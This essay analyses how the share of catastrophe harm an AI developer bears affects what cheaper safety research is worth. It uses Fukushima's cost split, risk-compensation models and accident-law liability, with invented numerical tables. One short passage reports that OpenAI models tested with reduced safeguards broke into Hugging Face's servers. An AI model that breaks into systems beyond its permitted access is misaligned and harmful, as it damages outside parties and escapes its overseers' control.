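# Who Bears the Cost of an AI Catastrophe, and What Cheaper Safety Is Then Worth

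## The cost of a catastrophe and the price of safety

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan set off a tsunami, and three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco). In December 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, about $188 billion. Obayashi and Hamada (2016), in *Japan Doubles Fukushima Disaster-Related Cost to $188 Billion*, reported that Tepco, the company that caused the harm, was to pay 15.9 trillion yen, or about 74 percent. Its competitors were to pay about 18 percent, with 3.7 trillion yen coming from Japan's other major utilities and 0.24 trillion from newer electricity companies. Obayashi and Hamada name no payer for the remaining 1.7 trillion or so, about 8 percent, which presumably fell to everyone else.

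Tepco's original owners probably bore less than 74 percent of the cost. The state effectively nationalized Tepco after the accident, so the public pays part of the company's share. The government also advances the compensation money, and electricity companies across Japan then repay it from their customers' bills, or taxpayers do, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Tepco’s Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) gives newer figures of 23.4 trillion yen in total and about 17 trillion for Tepco, which leaves the company's share almost unchanged at 73 percent. These totals leave out some of the harm. More than 164,000 residents lost their homes temporarily or permanently, and seven court rulings ordered the government and Tepco to pay evacuees more than the official guidelines recommended.

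Companies that develop advanced AI face the same question about accidents that have not happened yet. A developer that expects to bear the whole cost of a catastrophe has a stronger reason to prevent one than a developer that expects others to bear it. Research can make AI safety cheaper, but how much good that does depends on who would bear the harm, and the people who model competition between AI developers disagree even about the direction of the effect.

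### Who bears the harm

The *private share*, θ, is the fraction of a catastrophe's total harm that the responsible developer counts as its own cost. It ranges from 0 (none of the harm) to 1 (all of it). *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competing developers, uses a similar quantity, the cost a developer itself faces in a disaster, as one measure of how safety-conscious that developer is.

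θ depends on the loss a developer expects while it is still deciding how careful to be, so the bill after a catastrophe is only a rough guide. A company that counts on a government rescue will take into account a smaller loss than it eventually has to pay. A company may also be *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award because they exceed its assets and insurance. Tepco would probably have been in that position without state support. A judgment-proof company's θ excludes the damages it could never pay.

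The harm comes in three kinds. *Developer-only harm* falls only on the developer that caused the catastrophe. *To regulate or not* (2019), a game-theoretic study of a race for AI supremacy, assumes this kind of harm. Participants who skip safety procedures advance faster but run a "personal" risk of a disaster in which they would lose the payoffs they have built up.

*Industry-wide harm* falls on every competing developer, whichever of them caused it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how far to push AI capabilities beyond a slowly rising safety threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman likewise sets every firm's payoff to zero after a disaster, so careful firms lose as much as the careless one.

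*Outside harm* falls on people who are not developers, and no developer counts it. In a small case in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. A lawsuit would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent, which Weil thought might be quite difficult in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* To the extent that OpenAI neither pays nor expected to pay, the cost of the break-in is outside harm.

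A developer's θ includes only its own share of an industry-wide harm, not its rivals' shares. Suppose a catastrophe would hurt three equal developers equally and nobody else. Each has a θ of one third. A developer that would bear a third of the harm while the public bore the rest also has a θ of one third, but its competitive position is quite different because an accident would leave its rivals unhurt and ahead. Predicting how a race will go therefore requires knowing both θ and who would bear the rest of the harm.

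Economists call a cost an *externality* when one party's decision imposes it on others and the deciding party ignores it. Developer-only harm creates no externality, outside harm is entirely an externality, and industry-wide harm is partly one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls that part the hazard externality, because each AI company gains from arriving earlier but bears only some of the danger its speed adds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) distinguishes industry-wide harm from the textbook externality, in which a third party bears the whole cost, and argues that the two call for different analysis.

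Governments already face this gap between private and social cost as a policy problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists market failures among four groups of challenges that make AI risk hard to manage. According to the report, private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI, whose victims bear psychological and social costs that are not part of the product's development cost.

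Competition widens the gap in their account, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Countries that view AI as strategically important face a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues do not assume that the courts will close the gap, because although victims can sue under existing law, responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and outsiders can seldom trace a harm to a particular design choice. The passage is good evidence that the concern is mainstream, but it gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is.

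Several US senators from both parties applied the same reasoning around the start of October 2026, when they pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that liability would give AI companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue AI agents and other harms, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

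### What it means for safety to become cheaper

A developer gives up money, time, or performance to make its systems safer. *Cheaper safety* means giving up less to reach a given level of safety. In *To regulate or not*, careful participants bear a direct cost and move more slowly. Tan uses the field's phrase "alignment tax" for the progress a developer loses to safety testing. Cheaper computing power is different from cheaper safety because the same chips also make systems more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that cheaper inputs can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster with added computing power.

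Much depends on whether developers have to pay for safety. They have to pay for extra months of testing, for example, and even if the price falls, each developer still decides whether to pay it. A safety insight can instead come free with the technology. If researchers publish a better training method and every developer adopts it as a matter of course, systems of a given capability become safer without anyone choosing to spend more on safety.

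Gan's model of a company approaching superhuman AI includes both the cost of a catastrophe and the price of safety. The company starts with 5 percent of its computing power in safety research. Half of its learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for safety research, so quadrupling that share to 20 percent makes total learning only one and a half times as fast. The additional 15 percent has to be taken from serving customers or improving the product.

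For a given level of safety knowledge, a more capable system is also riskier. This is the *safety-performance tradeoff*. A developer can usually get a better product by accepting more danger, until it reaches the *performance boundary*, the level beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive.

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, which cancels part or all of the gain. Seat belts are the usual example. Some drivers go faster when they wear them, so the belts save lives, but fewer than they would if everyone drove as before. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, argues that the effect is more worrying in AI because companies will take more risk to beat their rivals.

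Developers race partly for the technology and partly for a *contest prize*, which is what a developer gains by finishing ahead of its rivals, beyond what it gains from the technology itself. Each developer's best choice then depends on what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per developer, in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. Modellers predict the effect of cheaper safety by comparing the equilibrium before the price falls with the equilibrium after every developer has adjusted.

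### Three ways to measure the benefit

The most obvious measure of the benefit of cheaper safety is the fall in catastrophe risk, in percentage points of probability. The gain in total welfare is a broader measure. It adds up everyone's gains, including those from better products, and subtracts everyone's losses, including expected harm and safety spending. The *uncaptured gain* is the part of the benefit that goes to others rather than the developer.

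An example with invented numbers shows how much the three can differ. A catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. A developer with no rivals can release either a cautious system, which earns 10 units and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, or a fast one, which earns 13 units and carries a 30 percent risk. A new safety method then cuts either risk to a third. Welfare means the developer's earnings minus expected harm and any payment for the method. For simplicity, this leaves out users' benefits.

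Suppose θ is 0.20, so that the developer counts 20 of the 100 units. Before the method exists, the cautious system is worth 10 minus 2, or 8, to the developer, and the fast one is worth 13 minus 6, or 7, so the developer chooses the cautious one. If the method is free, the fast system is worth 13 minus 2, or 11, and the cautious one about 9.3, so the developer switches to the fast one and the risk stays at 10 percent. The same arithmetic gives the following results for other private shares and for a method that costs 2 units.

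| Private share θ | Price of the method | Catastrophe risk, before and after | Gain in total welfare | Uncaptured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | free | 30% → 10% | 20 | 19 |
| 0.20 | free | 10% → 10% | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | free | 10% → 3.3% | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 units | 30% → 30% (developer does not buy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2 units | 10% → 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 units | 10% → 3.3% | 4.7 | 0 |

At θ = 0.20, the free method leaves risk unchanged but raises welfare, because the developer trades all of the added safety for a better product. An economist would therefore see value in the method, even though someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe would call it useless.

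The free method does more good at θ = 0.05 than at any other value in the table, and nearly all of that good goes to people other than the developer. Because the developer gains only 1 unit itself, it will not pay 2 for the method, even though the purchase would leave society 18 units better off. A large uncaptured gain can therefore mean that cheaper safety has greatly benefited the public, or, if the gain is only potential, that nobody able to provide it has much reason to.

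None of the three measures shows how safe the world ends up. The developer with θ = 0.05 improves the most because it started with the highest risk, and even with the free method, its system is three times as risky as the fully accountable developer's.

Analysts can also disagree about whose welfare to count. Gan's main benchmark is the pace that would be best for the AI companies jointly. Gan notes that this differs from the social optimum because it omits benefits to consumers and losses outside the companies. Tan's benchmark for two racing players includes the ruin of both, which is twice the loss either player counts alone. Including harm to others would raise the social cost further without changing what either player takes into account.

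### Three positions

One view, based on the model of Trager and colleagues, is that cheaper safety reduces risk most reliably when developers bear little of the harm, because such developers already push performance as far as they can and cannot convert added safety into more performance. A rival view is that cheaper safety helps only if developers bear the harm, because a developer that loses little in a catastrophe has little reason to buy safety even at a low price. Tan argues that harm shared by all competitors does not slow a race, however large the harm, because it falls equally on the developer that deploys first and the one that waits, and so does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting.

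## The case that cheaper safety helps most when developers bear little of the harm

The claim that cheaper safety helps most when developers bear little of the harm comes from a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Their August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, sets out the model, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains its main results. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) presents an interactive version on its page *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (December 2022). The page opens with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with human values at little loss of performance. They tell every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are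 just as risky as before.

### How a breakthrough can leave risk unchanged

Trager and colleagues represent the safety-performance tradeoff as a curve that shows the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. Each company picks a point on the curve. If it accepts more risk, it can expect a more capable system as long as no disaster occurs, much as an investor can expect a higher return from a riskier stock.

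A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so each company can make its system safer at the same performance or improve its performance at the same risk. A company that kept the whole gain as safety would fall behind rivals that used it for performance, so they all move along the new curve towards more performance and more risk. Modeling Cooperation shows a case in which they keep moving until risk returns to its original level.

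A company already at the performance boundary cannot get a noticeably better system by taking more risk. It therefore has no reason to trade the added safety for performance, and the breakthrough reduces risk by the full amount. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when AI companies are "not safety-conscious", because they would already be at the boundary. Somewhat safety-conscious companies are holding performance back, and a small improvement encourages them to hold back less. For them, only the largest improvements are sure to make the equilibrium safer. In one of the app's plots, total safety stays the same as the cost of alignment starts to fall, and rises only once the cost is low enough for companies to reach the boundary.

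### One breakthrough and three private shares

Modeling Cooperation's argument is about how companies behave, and one possible reason for that behaviour is that they bear only a small share of the harm (θ). An example with invented numbers isolates the effect of θ. It has one developer and no rivals, so it is much simpler than the model of Trager and colleagues.

The developer chooses a performance level p between 0 and 1, where 1 is the performance boundary, and gains 10p. The probability of a catastrophe is kp²/2, so risk grows faster than performance. A catastrophe does 100 units of harm. Safety progress lowers k from 0.4 to 0.3 at no cost to the developer, which cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 25 percent at any given performance level. Welfare is 10p minus expected harm, which assumes that the social value of performance equals the developer's gain.

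The developer counts only the fraction θ of the harm, so it chooses performance p to maximize 10p − 100θkp²/2. A small increase in p adds 10 per unit to its gains and 100θkp per unit to the expected harm it counts. These are equal at p = 1/(10θk), so the developer chooses that level, or 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

| Private share θ | Performance | Catastrophe risk | Welfare | Change in the developer's own payoff |
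|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 → 1 | 20% → 15% | −10 → −5 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 → 0.83 | 7.8% → 10.4% | −1.6 → −2.1 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 1.25% → 1.67% | 1.25 → 1.67 | +0.4 |

When the developer bears a tenth of the harm (θ = 0.1), the formula gives a performance level of 2.5 before the breakthrough and 3.3 after it. Both exceed the maximum of 1, so performance stays at 1 and risk falls by the full 25 percent. Expected harm drops from 20 units to 15, and nine tenths of that reduction goes to people other than the developer.

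At θ = 0.4, the developer held performance at 0.63 because of the danger, and the breakthrough lets it raise performance by a third. Since risk depends on the square of performance, this increase alone would raise risk by 78 percent, which more than cancels the breakthrough's 25 percent reduction. The developer's earnings rise by 2.1 units and expected harm rises by 2.6. The developer still gains because it counts only 1.0 of the 2.6, but society is worse off.

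A developer with θ = 1 also raises performance by a third, and its risk rises by a third too. But it counts all the harm, so it accepts the extra risk only because the extra performance is worth more. Welfare therefore rises by a third.

Below the boundary, the developer's choice makes expected harm equal to 5p/θ. Each extra unit of performance adds 10 to earnings and 5/θ to expected harm, so welfare rises with performance only if θ is above one half. This breakthrough reduces risk if θ is below about 0.29 and increases it if θ is higher.

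A large enough breakthrough would reduce risk for all three developers. At θ = 0.4, risk keeps climbing as k falls to 0.25, where the developer hits the boundary with a risk of 12.5 percent. Risk then falls, but returns to 7.8 percent only when k is about 0.16, or 61 percent below its starting value. For the fully accountable developer, k would need to fall by 94 percent before risk dropped below the original 1.25 percent. Modeling Cooperation's "largest" would have to mean improvements of this size.

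The breakthrough raises welfare most at θ = 0.1, but only to −5, so people would still be better off without the technology. Raising θ, the developer's private share, to 0.4 without any safety progress would have raised welfare from −10 to −1.6, a larger gain than the breakthrough's. The argument therefore supports funding safety research when θ is low, but it doesn't justify keeping θ low.

The welfare results also depend on treating 10p as the social value of performance. Suppose half of the developer's gain comes at its rivals' expense, so that society gains only 5p. The fully accountable developer then behaves as before, but welfare is zero both before and after the breakthrough. Benefits to users that the developer cannot charge for would raise the welfare figures.

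### Other reasons a developer may be at the boundary

A developer can be careless about safety while bearing a large share of the harm. In the illustration, a developer with θ = 0.4 that thought the risk was a quarter of its true size would choose the same performance as one with θ = 0.1. A developer with θ = 0.4 that had four times as much to gain from performance, perhaps because the contest prize is large, would also make that choice.

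Rivalry between states can have this effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. A disaster harms both states equally, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one. The model varies "enmity", which is how much a state loses when its rival wins. When enmity is high, states are more willing to deploy the most powerful version they can build, despite the danger to themselves. Improvements in safety are then more likely to reduce the overall risk because, as at θ = 0.1, the states have less caution left to abandon.

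How the winner of a race is decided also affects how hard the competitors push. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) relies on the same tradeoff between safety and performance. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

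In some industries, a company soon reaches the point where taking more risk brings no further benefit. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, points out that an airline with no concern for safety could offer its passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video. Racing drivers, by contrast, can significantly improve their chance of winning by driving a little faster. Trammell expects this difference to explain much of why risk compensation seems stronger in NASCAR, the American stock car series, than on ordinary roads, and stronger on roads than in aviation.

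θ is therefore a weaker guide to the benefit of cheaper safety than the illustration suggests. Whether a safety breakthrough will reduce risk depends on how far developers are holding back, which θ only partly determines.

### When the boundary is gradual

A hard limit at p = 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but real limits are more gradual. As Trammell explains, a developer close to the most useful system it could build gains almost nothing from further capability. Even a slight concern about safety will make it stop a little short of the limit, and if the system becomes safer, the developer will go a little closer. If planes became 1 percent safer, he would expect pilots to become slightly more careless or airlines to fly slightly more miles, but by less than 1 percent.

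The illustration can accommodate this if the developer's gain is bp − ap²/2 instead of 10p. Here b is the value of the first bit of performance, and a measures how quickly further performance loses its value. The gain peaks at p = b/a, which is what a developer with no concern for the danger would choose. With total harm H, a developer that counts the fraction θ maximizes

bp − ap²/2 − θHkp²/2,

and it does so by choosing p = b/(a + θHk). Putting that into kp²/2 gives a catastrophe risk of kb²/[2(a + θHk)²].

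The useful quantity is the elasticity of risk with respect to k, which is the percentage change in risk when k changes by 1 percent. It equals

(a − θHk)/(a + θHk).

If θ is zero, the elasticity is 1, and a small safety improvement reduces risk proportionally. As θHk rises, the developer offsets more of each improvement. When θHk equals a, the developer offsets all of it and risk does not change. When θHk exceeds a, the elasticity is negative and safety progress raises risk.

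When θHk equals a, the developer's performance is b/(2a), half of what it would choose if it ignored the danger. A small improvement reduces risk if the developer's performance is above this halfway point and increases risk if it is below. The one-half threshold comes from the squared terms and would differ with other curves. In this model, no developer with a positive θ passes on the full benefit of an improvement.

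Setting a and b to 10 puts the peak at p = 1, the same place as the old boundary. The breakthrough that lowers k from 0.4 to 0.3 now has these effects:

| Private share θ | Elasticity at k = 0.4 | Catastrophe risk | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 10.2% → 8.9% | −5.6 → −4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.23 | 3.0% → 3.1% | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.80% → 0.94% | 1.00 → 1.25 |

At θ = 0.1 the breakthrough reduces risk by 13 percent, about half the reduction with the hard boundary. At θ = 0.4 it still raises risk slightly, but it no longer reduces welfare. With this curve, safety progress can reduce welfare only if Hk is more than eight times a, and here it is four times a. The welfare loss at θ = 0.4 is therefore a less robust result than the rise in risk.

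Because the condition depends on k, safety progress also changes which developers would see lower risk from further progress. With these numbers, a small improvement reduces risk for developers with θ below 0.25 when k is 0.4, and for all those with θ below 1 once k has fallen to 0.1.

Trammell finds a similar pattern with a different formula. In his model, a lab's expected payoff is the probability of survival times C + v, where C is the capability of its system and v is the value it places on life without AI, compared with a catastrophe. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. The lab's best choice is C = S − v, or no AI at all if S is below v. If v is 1, for example, doubling S from 2 to 4 makes the lab raise C from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. If 3 is the highest capability available, the lab cannot raise C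 further when S doubles again to 8, and the probability of survival rises to 69 percent.

In this model, v plays a similar role to θH. It is what the lab stands to lose in a catastrophe apart from its gains from AI. A lab with more to lose is more cautious, so it has more caution to give up. Trammell's historical parallel is aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

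Safety improvements may also move the boundary by helping researchers develop higher-performing technologies, a possibility that Modeling Cooperation acknowledges its model leaves out. Some risk compensation would then occur even at the boundary, though probably less than among companies far below it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, could both lead to risk compensation and move the boundary. Trammell suggests that it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models by making AI more reliable. He distinguishes this from the possibility that the method itself enabled more advanced capabilities.

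### Why externalities can make compensation worse

One footnote in the post seems to contradict its main conclusion. In it, Modeling Cooperation says that negative externalities and a lack of regulation make emerging technologies more susceptible to worrisome risk compensation. Developers with a low θ impose the largest externalities, so one might expect cheaper safety to do the least good when θ is low.

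The case of θ = 0.4 resolves the contradiction. With the hard boundary, a developer with this θ and a fully accountable developer both respond to the breakthrough by raising performance by a third. The fully accountable developer bears all of the added danger itself, but the developer with θ = 0.4 leaves 60 percent of it to other people, who lose more than the developer gains. At θ = 0.1, other people bear an even larger share, but the developer does not react to the breakthrough because it has no further performance to gain. Compensation therefore does the most damage when a developer ignores much of the harm but counts enough of it to be holding back. For small improvements in the hard-boundary illustration, that means a θ between 0.25 and 0.5.

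A government that raised a developer's private share from 0.1 to 0.4 would therefore move the developer into the range where safety research can backfire. Raising the share would still be right, because risk at θ = 0.4 after the breakthrough is 10.4 percent, against 15 percent at θ = 0.1. But the government could no longer count on safety research alone to reduce risk further.

A limit on performance would solve that problem, and Trammell mentions policies that both improve safety and cap capability. In the hard-boundary illustration, suppose a regulator forbids the developer with θ = 0.4 from exceeding its original performance of 0.63. The breakthrough then cuts risk from 7.8 to 5.9 percent, and welfare rises from −1.6 to 0.4. The cap prevents a cautious developer from responding to safer technology by raising performance, as the hard boundary already prevents a reckless one.

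The kind of safety research also matters. Modeling Cooperation says that insights can reduce risk when they do not scale with performance. For example, a developer might face a 2 percent chance that thieves steal its system, regardless of how well the system performs. Removing that risk does not change how much danger extra capability adds, so the developer has no reason to choose a different system, and the whole reduction remains. Trammell similarly favours work on the medium-capability system that a lab was going to deploy anyway, provided the work does not also make a more capable and more dangerous system safe enough to release. He adds that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems.

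The other two exceptions in Modeling Cooperation's list concern who receives the improvement. Making only the leader's technology safer can reduce risk, presumably because the rivals have no new safety to trade for performance. Helping the laggard can reduce risk when the leader is at the boundary and cannot respond by pushing further. Both would require researchers to share a discovery selectively, but the puzzle assumes they tell everyone.

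### How likely a rise in risk is

Modeling Cooperation treats an outright rise in risk as highly unlikely in practice. In its model, risk rises only if the safety improvement scales to all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. The illustration shares the first assumption, because a fall in k reduces risk by the same proportion at every level of performance. It has no competition, but the developer still has a strong reason to keep increasing performance because, with the hard boundary, every unit is worth 10 until the developer reaches the limit.

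How much risk rises depends heavily on such choices. With the hard boundary, risk at θ = 0.4 goes up by 33 percent. If risk grows with the fifth power of performance instead of the square, it goes up by only 7 percent, because danger increases so steeply that the developer can raise performance only a little. The gradual boundary reduces the rise to about 5 percent. These cases fit the app's typical result, in which competition cancels a small improvement, better than they fit a serious backfire.

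Three of the five researchers behind the web app nonetheless report, as a central result of their work on states, that safety research can raise the overall risk. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, the states can settle into an equilibrium in which neither deploys it. If safety research brings that risk below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium has both states deploying it at every stage, and the overall risk is higher than before. The same pattern appeared in numerical checks over a wide range of values. It also appeared when a disaster harmed mainly the state that caused it, so the effect does not depend on all competitors sharing the harm.

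Two features of this model make a reversal easier to obtain. First, the improvement applies only to the most dangerous way of deploying the technology and leaves the safer option as risky as before, so all of the progress favours the dangerous choice. Second, the states choose among a few distinct versions of the technology, so their behaviour changes in jumps, whereas an AI developer can often make smaller adjustments, such as delaying a release by a month or withholding one feature. The result is therefore a good warning about research that makes only the riskiest systems safer, but weaker evidence about safety research in general.

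Evidence from outside AI suggests that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Trammell reports that many later studies in other domains, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or no such compensation, although there is strong evidence of it in NASCAR. He warns that compensation may be slow and therefore hard to detect, since drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer. This delay is itself beneficial, because risk is lower until drivers adjust their behaviour.

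Competitors may hardly respond to the level of danger at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices followed the changing state of the race, not the level of risk or the players' own attitudes to risk. If AI companies behaved like that, they would not take more risk just because their systems had become safer, and a safety breakthrough would keep most of its benefit. But companies can study a new safety method for months before they decide what to release, so an idealised game is weak evidence of how they would behave. Gan instead addresses the question of size with a race model calibrated to a period of rapid AI progress.

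The central empirical question is how much AI developers are holding back. A reader of Trammell's essay objected in 2024 that he saw no "meaningful restraint", and that without it there would be no compensation and safety work would be "purely good". Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Once a developer can build a system that offers enormous benefits but also poses a large risk, fear of a catastrophe may lead the developer to choose much lower performance than it otherwise would. On that view, safety breakthroughs would lose some of their effect just as systems became dangerous enough to make developers cautious.

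All of these models assume that developers weigh safety against performance consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, which analyses a similar tradeoff, cautions that lost usefulness is one important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not most of the explanation. A developer might reject a measure that barely reduces usefulness, for reasons the models leave out. The puzzle about the failed breakthrough and the argument for low private shares also assume that companies will use the new method once they know about it. A developer with a low θ may refuse to pay for a method that would greatly benefit society, so the results can be quite different when developers have to buy safety, as in *Safety and performance with competing managers*.

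## The case that developers must bear the harm before cheaper safety helps

The economics of accident law leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from the model of Trager and colleagues. When safety costs money, a developer whose private share (θ) of the harm is 0 has no financial reason to buy it at any price, so making safety cheaper does not lead that developer to buy more.

### How much care an injurer buys

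The basic model of accident law has an injurer, who can take precautions, and a victim, who cannot. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

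Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 5, while high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes, so its costs match society's and it chooses moderate care. With no liability, it takes no care, because precautions would cost it money and bring it nothing.

These two cases correspond to θ = 1 and θ = 0. With Shavell's numbers, moderate care saves an injurer 5θ and costs it 3, so it is worth taking only if θ is above 0.6. An injurer that bears half the loss (θ = 0.5) therefore takes no more care than one that bears none.

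Now suppose that a new method halves the cost of care. The fully liable injurer switches from moderate to high care, and the total cost to society falls from 13 to 11. An injurer with θ = 0.5 goes from no care to moderate care, and the total falls from 15 to 11.5. An injurer with θ = 0.1 still takes no care, because moderate care would cost it 1.5 and save it only 0.5. Of the three cases, the total falls most at θ = 0.5, where the injurer starts taking care. The benefit of cheaper safety therefore does not always rise with θ, but it is zero when θ is zero.

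### A price cut at four private shares

An AI developer can usually adjust its precautions by small amounts. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models this case with an injurer who spends x on care and has probability p(x) of causing an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A developer that bears a share θ of the harm instead minimizes x + θp(x)h.

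This example uses invented numbers to show how much θ matters. The developer chooses s, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would do H = 100 units of harm. Safety costs cs²/2, so each further step costs more than the last, and c sets how expensive safety is overall. An extra unit of s saves the developer θH and costs it cs, so the developer buys safety until the two are equal, at s = θH/c. Research then lowers c from 200 to 150.

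| Private share θ | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Gain in total welfare | Developer's saving | Uncaptured gain | Total gain ÷ developer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 5% → 6.7% | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25% → 33% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 50% → 67% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 1 |

The risks are unrealistically high because this illustration assumes that a developer that buys no safety is certain to cause a catastrophe. Only the differences between the rows matter. Every developer with a positive θ buys a third more safety after the price cut, but a third of 5 percentage points is much less than a third of 50.

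Welfare here is minus the sum of the expected harm and the cost of safety. At the developer's choice of s, welfare is −H + (H²/c)(θ − θ²/2). The price cut raises H²/c from 50 to 66.7, so welfare rises by 16.7 × (θ − θ²/2).

Part of that gain is the developer's own saving, 16.7 × θ²/2. Halving θ quarters this saving, because the developer buys half as much safety and the cost of safety rises with the square of the amount bought. The rest is the uncaptured gain, 16.7 × θ(1 − θ). The price cut makes the developer buy extra safety in proportion to θ, and a fraction 1 − θ of the harm this prevents would have fallen on others. The uncaptured gain is largest at θ = 0.5 and falls to zero at θ = 0, where the developer buys no extra safety, and at θ = 1, where none of the harm would have fallen on others.

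Raising θ can increase welfare much more than lowering the price. Moving the developer from θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.5 at the old price adds 14 units, compared with 1.6 for the price cut alone. Doing both adds about 20, more than the two separate gains combined, because a developer that cares more about the harm makes more use of the lower price.

The zero at θ = 0 rests on the assumption that a developer buys safety only to reduce its own expected losses. Redwood Research describes another possibility, in which employees who could quit persuade a developer to accept safety measures up to a fixed total cost. If a developer with θ = 0 agrees to spend 1 unit this way, the price cut raises its chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10 to 11.5 percent. This increase is worth 1.5 units to other people, nearly as much as the total gain at θ = 0.1. Redwood Research expects a fixed budget to work well if the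 people pressing for safety choose the measures and judge them well. If the pressure comes from a poorly informed public or regulators with other priorities, a developer has reason to buy whatever satisfies them, which may reduce risk very little.

### Who should pay for the research

Society's total gain divided by the developer's saving is 2/θ − 1, which rises as θ falls even though both the gain and the saving shrink. Suppose the research behind the price cut costs 1 unit. A developer with θ = 1 or θ = 0.5 would save more than that and should fund the research on its own, so a grant from a government or philanthropist would mostly replace the developer's money. A developer with θ = 0.1 would save only 0.08 and would not pay, so without an outside funder society would miss a gain of 1.6.

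In one respect, a lower θ strengthens the case for outside funding. The developer is less likely to do worthwhile research itself, so a grant is more likely to fund research that would not otherwise happen.

A funder cannot decide how much to spend from the ratio alone. At θ = 0.01 the ratio is 199, but the total gain is less than 0.2 units, so research costing 1 unit would be a waste of money. The best opportunities may be at intermediate values of θ. If θ is 0.5 and the research costs 3 units, the developer would pay up to 2.1 of them. A grant of slightly more than 0.9 units would get the research done and leave society about 3.3 units better off after all costs.

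Outside funders have a reason to support the research even when developers are fully accountable (θ = 1), because other developers may also benefit from it. Suppose five such developers could each cause a separate catastrophe, and all of them can use the new method. The one that invents it saves 8.3 units, and the other four together save 33. If the inventor cannot charge them, it counts only its own savings, a fifth of the total.

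Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014), in *It’s All in the Mix!*, analyse this problem for two polluting firms. Each firm's technology depends on its own research plus a fraction of the other's. Strict liability leads both firms to pollute the right amount for the technology they have, but each ignores the benefit of its research to the other. A research subsidy equal to that benefit solves the problem, provided the government knows each firm's research costs. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, found that liability alone produces the best technology only under very restrictive conditions.

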